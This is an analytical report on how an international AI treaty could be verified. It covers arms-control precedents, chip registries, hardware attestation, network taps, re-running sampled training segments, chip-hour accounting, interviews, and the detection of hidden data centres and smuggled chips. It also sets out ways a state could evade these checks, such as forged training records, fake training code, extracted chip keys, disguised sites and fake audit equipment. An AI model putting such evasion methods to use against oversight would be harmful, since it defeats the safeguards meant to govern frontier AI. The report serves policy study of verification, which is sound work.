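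Without inspectors, the biological treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which had helped to sponsor it, from expanding a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989. Inspectors do not guarantee compliance, however. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2013 and gave them up, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The chemical treaty also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so.

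AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons. Developers need a large industrial plant to train a frontier model, as an army does to make nerve gas, but the finished model can be copied, much as a germ multiplies.

### When inspection reveals too much

The American objection to biological inspections reflects a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections must reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to win an arms race or a war. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the states make no deal, even though a deal would save both money.

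They set this out in a model where one state may secretly arm and another watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that inspectors detect one. The effort costs k and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. S is the most that the deal can offer the state for keeping its word, which it loses if the others find out. Leaving aside the discounting of later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

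[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The term in brackets is the chance that the others find out, either because the weapon works and becomes known or because inspectors catch the attempt first. If λ = 0.2, G = 20, k = 1 and S = 5, the condition becomes 1 + 4τ ≥ 3, so inspectors have to detect cheating at least half the time. If the effort is slightly more likely to succeed (λ = 0.25) and the other values stay the same, they have to detect it about 73% of the time.

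Suppose that any inspection good enough to detect more than 60% of cheating would also reveal enough secrets to make the inspecting state prefer an attack. A deal is then possible only in the slower case. These invented numbers illustrate why a weapon that a state can build quickly is harder to control.

Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden his weapons also protected him, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

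Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which take years to build and are easy for spies to count. They made no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only intrusive inspections could have shown whether they had. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles after replacing a plan for "anytime, anywhere" inspections with a narrower one. At one missile factory, a sensor would check whether each missile that left was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

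The theory's weak point is that it is hard to measure how dangerous an inspection seemed to states except by whether they accepted it. The Soviet view of inspections changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the new leadership may explain the missile treaty just as well as the new sensor does. Still, the theory explains a pattern that mistrust alone does not. If mistrust were the only obstacle, states could overcome it by admitting as many inspectors as the other side wanted.

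AI data centres look like a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst where the equipment being inspected closely resembles civilian equipment and is kept near other secrets. A data centre may hold the parameters of unreleased models, customers' data and work for an intelligence agency, all on the same kind of chip. An inspector who copies a model's parameters has the model itself, whereas one who learns how an enrichment plant works would still have to build it. An AI inspectorate would need something like the missile sensor, which lets inspectors check one fact without learning anything else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually check data centres this way, but many of the necessary devices do not yet exist.

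Baker and colleagues also note that a regime could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. That seems sensible, provided that governments don't take refusal as proof of a secret model, as some took Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as proof of hidden weapons.

### Chips and nuclear material compared

| | Nuclear material | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | Inspectors weigh and measure it, with some error | Separate items that can carry serial numbers | Chips |
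| Suppliers | Mines and enrichment plants in many countries | A few companies make nearly all advanced chips | Chips |
| Civilian use | Most reactor fuel is too weak for a bomb | The same chips run ordinary services and train frontier models | Nuclear material |
| Copying of the product | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy a model | Nuclear material |
| Speed of breakout | Weeks or longer to turn material into a weapon | Operators can switch to forbidden work at once and may finish in weeks | Nuclear material |

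Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material. They do not evaporate, stick to pipes or decay into something else, so a discrepancy in the records means either a mistake or a missing chip. But the number of chips makes accounting difficult. If the world had ten million advanced AI chips and inspectors accounted for 99.9% of them, 10,000 would still be missing. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 29 days. A missing chip also matters more each year because improved algorithms can do more with the same hardware, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed since 1970.

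The small number of chip suppliers would help a treaty, because inspectors could register each chip at the factory. Pakistan and Iran built centrifuges with smuggled designs and parts, but no country has yet produced the most advanced chips without foreign equipment. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to trace, and China is working hard to make its supply chain independent.

The comparison starts to fail when inspectors must distinguish civilian from prohibited use. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, whereas a weapon needs about 90%. Inspectors can measure a sample's enrichment, and a high level where it isn't expected is a warning sign. A chip helping to train a forbidden model looks the same as one forecasting the weather, and it leaves no particles for an inspector to collect. The nearest equivalent to enrichment is the number of chips and how closely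 they are connected, but ordinary AI services also use large connected groups.

Late detection is much less useful for AI than for nuclear material because a trained model can be copied. If inspectors find that plutonium has been missing for a month, the state can still make only as many bombs as the missing material allows. A model is complete as soon as training ends, and its copies are easy to store. At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Eleven H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a working copy, and the MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. Running thousands of copies would still take a large data centre, so inspectors could limit how widely a state used a forbidden model even if they had failed to prevent its training.

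Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from permitted activity to a weapon. A state with nuclear material must remove it from safeguards, perhaps enrich it further, turn it into metal and assemble the bomb. Operators of a data centre only have to start a different program. With 100,000 H100s, they could in principle repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in 11 days. Inspectors who came twice a year, roughly the average for nuclear sites, would probably miss the whole run and find every chip in place on both visits.

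### Which parts carry over

Nuclear accounting carries over best. States could declare their data centres, and inspectors could count the chips, compare them with factory records and reconcile the totals using the same equation as for plutonium. Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved the chips between visits. An AI treaty should also copy the duty to make complete declarations and the right to visit undeclared sites, reforms that followed the Iraqi discovery, and make both compulsory from the start. A board that hears evidence and reports violations is worth copying too, although the Iranian case suggests setting a deadline for its report.

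Occasional visits don't carry over to AI because breakout is too fast. Nuclear safeguards also assume that material in its proper place is harmless, but chips can be misused without being moved. A seal on a rack of servers can show that the chips are still there, but not what they have computed.

In a state with full safeguards, the IAEA tries to detect the removal of declared material, the misuse of declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities. Baker and colleagues arrive at a similar division for AI, in which inspectors would check declared uses of chips, confirm that these account for everything that known data centres do, and look for hidden ones. A state could misuse a declared nuclear reactor by secretly putting uranium into it to make plutonium, but that takes physical work, which cameras and samples can reveal. Misusing a declared data centre would be the easiest way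 to cheat on AI rules, and the methods inherited from nuclear safeguards would detect almost none of it.

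## Checking the data centres a state declares

To catch a state that misuses a declared data centre, inspectors must find out what its chips computed. Suppose a developer declares a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, which would occupy 16,000 H100 chips for 69 days and take 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors must confirm that the chips are where the state says, that they did the declared work, and that this work took up all their time.

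Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then check that the recorded training produces those snapshots. They would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a secret stock. Much of the later work aims to fix weaknesses in this scheme.

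In July 2025, Baker and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to work out how states could check large-scale AI work. They reviewed published research and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and machine learning, mostly to look for errors and omissions in their own analysis. They concluded that states could eventually do these checks in six largely independent ways, which they call layers. Their report is a working paper without formal peer review, and it gives no dates. They are confident because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is weaker evidence than a working system.

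| Layer | What inspectors collect | What it could show | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records from the chips | Which code and data produced a model | Skilled attackers can probably break current features | Basic features on sale, secure ones not |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Work that differs from the declaration | Nobody has solved the analysis | Research needed |
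| Sensors, with re-running of work | Power readings, training records | False records and unexplained chip use | Imprecise, and open to forged records | Parts exist, the full method does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any violation that staff know about | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Contradictions in the official account | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
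| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports | Any violation | Hard for other states to confirm | In use for other weapons |

### Registering and locating the chips

A chip registry combines the manufacturer's sales records with the owners' declarations to list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting the chips in the racks immediately if governments let them in.

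Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question left, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by answering late, but it cannot seem closer. Inspectors can therefore tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Beijing, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer in the chip's place.

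*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks such methods by readiness. It expects software versions of this check soon but describes versions built into hardware as still needing research. Commercial and political interest has come mainly from concern about smuggling. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed location checks for exported advanced chips. An inspector could not use either to find out what a chip was doing.

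### Chips that report on themselves

The first layer uses two features that some AI chips already have. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved basic software, so inspectors could approve only software that records what the chip runs and signs a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while an agreed program works on it, so two parties can get a result without seeing each other's data. Developers have published a limited version of the certificate software.

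This layer gives inspectors the clearest view, because the chip handles the code and data directly, while every other method infers them from outside. But the inspected party owns the chip and may have months to attack it in private. Baker and colleagues found that such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

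*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chips with new security features would take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Nvidia and Huawei might have to help design these chips.

Some proposals would let inspectors disable chips as well as monitor them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists remote deactivation as a possible tool for cases where the treaty's council cannot verify compliance. This would make cheating harder, but anyone who stole or abused this power could shut down another country's AI services. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. It would be wiser to leave remote deactivation out of a first agreement, since governments would be more likely to accept chips that can be monitored but not disabled.

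### Devices on the network

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data, and a tap on the cables between them can copy some of it. Inspectors would compare the copies with what the declared program should have sent. Engineers could fit existing equipment with taps from a supplier that both sides had vetted.

A tap on a link between servers could keep only a random sample of the data, because the link can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips are faster still, and engineers would have to redesign proprietary parts to tap them. Nobody yet knows how to prove, even from good samples, that the chips ran only the declared program. Encryption on the links would hide the contents unless the developer shared the keys.

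*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a machine learning conference in Seoul, proposes watching the data centre's connection to the outside world instead. Inspectors would have one place to guard rather than thousands. The method is meant to supply raw evidence of what the cluster did, and inspectors would still have to work out whether the declared work was genuine and allowed.

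Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that avoids most of this analysis. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. A chatbot's answers are short enough for a slow link to carry. Training a large model across several groups requires them to exchange adjustments to its parameters, which for Llama 3.1 fill about 810 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, one full exchange would take more than nine days. Developers can compress the adjustments and send them less often, so the speed limit would need a wide safety margin. The measure would not work for the run in this example, because a developer permitted to train on 16,000 chips needs fast links between them. It suits data centres that have declared they only run finished models.

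Another design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEG among its research priorities in April 2026.

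### Re-running a sample of the work

To check a training record, inspectors need the developer's code, its data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. They load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare their result with the developer's. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints over the 69 days, each segment would cover about ten minutes of work by the whole cluster.

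Suppose that a share f of the segments breaks the rule. A random check misses those segments with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments break the rule and inspectors check 300, this is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. The result barely depends on how many segments there are in total, as long as there are many more than 300. Shorter segments therefore make the check cheaper. Of 10,000 segments, 300 are 3% of the run, and inspectors with 1,000 H100s would need about 33 days to repeat them. If the developer had saved 100,000 checkpoints, the same number of checks would take just over three days. But the model's parameters alone would then fill 81,000 terabytes of storage, which would cost about $3.6 million at the $90 that Baker and colleagues quote for a two-terabyte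 drive. That is less than 1% of the price of the developer's chips.

The 95% figure depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the violation takes up at least 1% of the work. If it takes up 0.1%, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding it, and inspectors need about 3,000 to restore the 95% chance. The same holds when they check serial numbers against the registry. 300 random checks would probably reveal that chips were missing if 160 of the 16,000 were gone, but probably not if only 16 were.

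The sample also has to be random, and the developer must not be able to predict it or alter its records afterwards. Cryptography can reveal any alteration. The developer computes a short code, called a commitment, from each checkpoint and hands over all the codes before inspectors choose their sample. A commitment reveals nothing about the checkpoint, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the file.

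Above all, inspectors must be able to recognise a violation. If they notice only half of the bad segments they check, their chance of catching the developer falls from 95% to 78%. If the developer has found a forgery that they never notice, that chance falls to zero however many segments they check. Sampling is also likely to miss a forgery that affects very few segments. For example, a developer could join the records of two training runs, leaving only one impossible step, where the two records meet. If there are 10,000 segments, checking 300 gives a 3% chance of including that step. To catch it reliably, inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

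Honest developers can also fail a check, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The rounding errors then differ slightly, so a repeated segment may not match the original exactly. If each honest segment had a one in 1,000 chance of looking false, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 26% of honest runs. Inspectors should therefore look again when they find a mismatch, and require more evidence before making an accusation.

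Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested defences against forged training records in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A developer might, for example, work backwards from a finished model and invent data that seem to lead to it. They showed that inspectors can make this much harder by requiring the developer to use random starting parameters and a random data order that it can't choose. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on last. The experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier. A random data order is also difficult to impose on reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training.

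A state could also declare fake training code. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that copies finished parameters hidden in the data, so re-running it would give exactly the declared result every time. Inspectors would have to examine the program's structure as well as its output, and it is not yet clear which tests would be enough.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-running cannot reveal work that the developer left out of its records. For that, inspectors have to compare the declared work with everything the chips could have done in the time, much as a nuclear inspector balances stocks of plutonium. Power meters can show how many hours each server was active. The declared work explains

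chip-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the program achieves. An H100 can in theory perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% utilisation, the declared run explains about 26.4 million chip-hours. The meters should show about 26.5 million (16,000 chips for 69 days), so the books balance.

But the developer may have run its program more efficiently than it admits. At 50% utilisation, the declared run needs only 21.1 million chip-hours. The other 5.4 million could support a secret run of almost 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly ten times the largest run that the MIRI draft would normally allow. If inspectors guard against this by assuming 50%, an honest developer that achieves 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours.

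Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency. This would give a rival technical help, but only a limited amount, because developers commonly reach about 50% efficiency in training already. Inspectors could also compare a chip's power use over time with the pattern that the declared program should produce. But power use also depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An error of 1% on the example run is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

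This imprecision limits which treaties the six layers can support. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for 60 days perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI draft's cap. The layers are therefore much better suited to a rule about the largest models than to that draft. Better algorithms would widen this gap by reducing the computation needed to train an equally capable model.

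### The people who did the work

Large AI projects employ many people who could notice a false declaration. The published lists of contributors have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be over 99%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew. In practice the chances are not independent, because fear or loyalty can keep a whole team silent, but the comparison shows why a violator would tell as few people as possible.

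A state might watch its employees' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues propose in-person meetings. The developer would regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long one could not expose a whistleblower. Each employee could read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say privately whether they were true. A whistleblower might also need money and asylum. A US financial regulator awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

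Interviews can expose even somewho does not intend to reveal anything. Inspectors could ask several engineers about the same week of training and compare their answers. Both sides would agree on the permitted topics beforehand so that inspectors could not use the questions to collect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

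These methods need little new technology, so they are the obvious place to start. They also provide a check on the other layers, since forging a training record or sabotaging a sensor takes skilled accomplices. But Harack and colleagues doubt that these methods alone could support an agreement, and they will become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research. A project with 20 human researchers and thousands of AI agents would have few people to interview.

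### Secrets, and hardware that neither side trusts

Inspectors who re-run a training segment need the developer's model, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspecting side supplies the machines and makes sure they run the tests correctly, while the inspected side guards the room, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves. The cluster outputs only a short answer, such as pass or fail.

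If each of the 300 checks produced one bit of information, the inspectors would take away 300 bits, while Llama 3.1's parameters contain about 6.5 trillion bits. Nobody could steal the model this way. But a useful training trick might fit into a few thousand bits, so the two sides would also have to limit the total number of questions inspectors could ask over the years.

The inspectors also have secrets to protect. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to fail them. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. It would process the developer's data and the inspectors' tests together without letting either side read the other's. The developer's own data centre would produce commitments during training, and the neutral one would use them to confirm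 that the developer had brought the real files.

All of this assumes that the computers do what their makers claim, and confirming that is the hardest problem in verification. American inspectors could not simply trust a certificate signed by a Huawei chip, nor could Chinese inspectors trust one signed by an Nvidia chip, because either government might have had its manufacturer add a hidden function that signs false certificates or leaks data. Chip security usually relies on trusting someone, such as the designer, the factory or the cloud company, but in a treaty between rivals all of them may be working for the other side.

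Looking inside the chip only partly solves the problem. Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer under an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. They can examine a random sample and use the rest. If 1% of the chips are sabotaged, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the hidden function is part of the official design, every chip has it, and engineers still have to recognise it among billions of components.

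Harack and colleagues think the solution is to move the checking to simpler devices outside the AI chip. A network tap doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could produce one together in an older factory and both examine the design. This seems the most promising approach, but it only reduces the problem, because the trusted cluster still has to repeat work that the developer did on advanced chips. If inspectors use the same kind of chip, it may contain the same hidden function, and if they use their own, the results will differ slightly even when the developer is honest.

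The trusted cluster is also a reason to doubt that the six layers are as independent as Baker and colleagues hope. Both the network taps and the sensors need secure computers to analyse what they collect, so a single flaw in those computers could defeat two layers at once.

### What engineers have built so far

The closest thing to a working example is a demonstration by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. According to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), the parties inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. Harack argues that regulators could use the same approach at scale today for commercial models. But the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, and Harack warns against relying on current confidential computing if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The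 demonstration showed that an outsider can test a model privately, but it was not meant to show that a developer had declared all its work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools closest to deployment mainly monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. The tools a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and proof of how a model was trained, are still in research and development. Little money has gone into developing them. Baker and colleagues cited $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 130 H100 chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

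The main studies disagree more about what governments can do before the technology is ready than about the technology itself. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace the missing technology. If chips cannot report their own work securely, inspectors can live at the data centre, watch the machines and read the code. This is technically sound, and governments would not have to wait for perfect hardware before starting a treaty. But inspectors who see more can also steal more, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that states would refuse access for that reason. Substituting access for technology is therefore most realistic for counting chips and guarding doors, where inspectors learn little, and least realistic for reading code.

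Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the technology. They judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many scattered sites and that algorithms improve quickly. They also say that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. That looks too optimistic, since they admit that many questions about the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unanswered. The five-year estimate is more believable, but the five years begin only when governments start paying for the work.

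## Finding the computing a state does not declare

Inspectors can read power meters and re-run training records only at sites they know about. A state that wanted to break an AI treaty could leave a data centre off its declaration, as Iraq did with its uranium enrichment, and train a forbidden model there. Whether other governments would notice depends mostly on how large the site has to be.

### The size of a hidden site

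The number of chips that a training run needs is

chips = C / (r × t)

where C is the run's total compute, r is the useful speed of one chip and t is the time available. At an H100's useful speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, over 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) needs

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200 chips

At 1.4 kW per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, about 3,200 chips draw 4.5 MW, about as much as 4,000 American homes. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 320,000 chips and 450 MW, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

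Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip. Its *Google Omaha*, an entry in its public catalogue of data centres, estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW for 2028, or 0.44 kW each.

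| Training run over 90 days | H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | At Omaha's 2026 efficiency | At its projected 2028 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.14 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 3.8 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 38 MW | 14 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | 380 MW | 140 MW |

The figures in the Omaha columns are slightly too low because they leave out cooling. A patient state could also use a smaller site by spreading the 10²⁷ FLOP run over a year, which would take about 94 MW at Omaha's 2026 efficiency. That is still a large industrial plant and would be hard to hide. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's cap, would be much easier because the 320 chips it needs would fit in about four shipping containers.

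### What gives a site away

| Clue | Who could notice it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Analysts with satellite images or building permits | A finished site may look like a warehouse |
| Cooling equipment | Analysts with satellite or aerial images | Small sites use the same equipment as hospitals and shops |
| Electricity use | Power companies | Other states rarely see their records, and a site may generate its own power |
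| Chip purchases | Manufacturers and customs officers | Smugglers forge documents |
| Staff | Intelligence agencies, and inspectors who hear from whistleblowers | Small sites need few people |

Satellites are among the "national technical means" of arms control, a state's own tools for watching others from outside. A state can use them without permission from the state it watches, whereas flying an aircraft overhead requires access to the other state's airspace. Epoch AI identifies data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. It compares images over time to see when builders cleared the land and put on the roof.

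*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how computing sites become harder to detect as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, although the chips need only about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

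Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on one test in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small and the owners were not hiding their sites, so the limit could be much higher for a disguised site. Intelligence agencies, however, may do better than one researcher. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

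Even if the 10 MW limit is right, a site just below it could still pose a risk. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold. At Omaha's projected 2028 efficiency, a 10 MW site could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, and algorithmic progress would make a model trained with that much computing more capable.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most offices, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. False alarms would multiply as analysts looked for smaller sites. If they scanned a million buildings for one hidden data centre, a method that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give them about 1,000 false alarms to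 investigate.

Outside researchers have located only part of the world's AI computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in Epoch's catalogue house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and it warns, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. China would be harder to survey than the United States. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, counts more than 250 AI data centres in China's national network. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects Beijing to conceal both its strengths and weaknesses in computing.

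Satellite images can also show a building without revealing its purpose. Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor in about 2001, inside a building that hid its shape. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images, but they identified it as a reactor only in 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside. The US National Academies consider human sources the surest way to find hidden stocks of nuclear weapons or material, and note that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors.

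A treaty can ban concealment itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to stop them from checking compliance. An AI treaty could likewise forbid states from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment. Other states could then object to the disguise without having to prove what the chips inside were computing.

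*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle run 100,000 H100s under the sea to hide them, but that large training runs currently need extensive hands-on maintenance, which is very difficult there. It recommends monitoring the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables, because a finished site would be much harder to find.

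### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart think governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because several small data centres can work together as one. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would have to search only for chips that a state had hidden before the treaty began.

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. TSMC makes the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that these plants are so few that governments could halt production altogether as a last resort. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and would be easier to find than the data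 centres it supplied.

They expect this concentration to last for some years, depending largely on how fast China improves its own production. According to a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants, mainly because its manufacturing equipment is weak. SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older lithography machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, foreign suppliers could lose their hold over China's chip production early in the next decade. Inspectors would then have to track Chinese chips from inside Chinese factories,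 which Beijing might resist more than checks in Taiwan or the Netherlands.

Chips already sold are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips sold to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. They think more work would leave only about a million unaccounted for. That is a guess at the largest possible secret stock, and no evidence shows that anyone has gathered those chips in one place. But if each was as fast as an H100, a million of them could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 29 days.

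### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are the closest existing test of chip tracking, although they lack the registry and foreign inspectors that a treaty would provide. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They combined public evidence with a probabilistic model. CNAS cites six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 a chip, about 60% more than the price in the MIRI draft, though it includes the servers.

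Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher partly because it covers more than one year. Epoch also says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is somewhat inconsistent with an interval that starts at 290,000. Both estimates depend on assumptions about undiscovered cases, so the wide ranges are appropriate. A developer with all 660,000 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 44 days, but they are divided among many buyers.

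Prosecutors brought several large smuggling cases in 2026. In March the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The indictment describes $2.5 billion in orders through a company in Southeast Asia and alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026)). The co-founder pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). In August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, and described an Nvidia manager as the central figure (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). Such a server normally holds eight chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, so the 130 servers could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about four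 months.

In the Supermicro case, according to the FBI, the defendants set up fake equipment to pass audits. Inspectors who only count equipment could be fooled in the same way, so they should also test a random sample of chips to confirm that they work.

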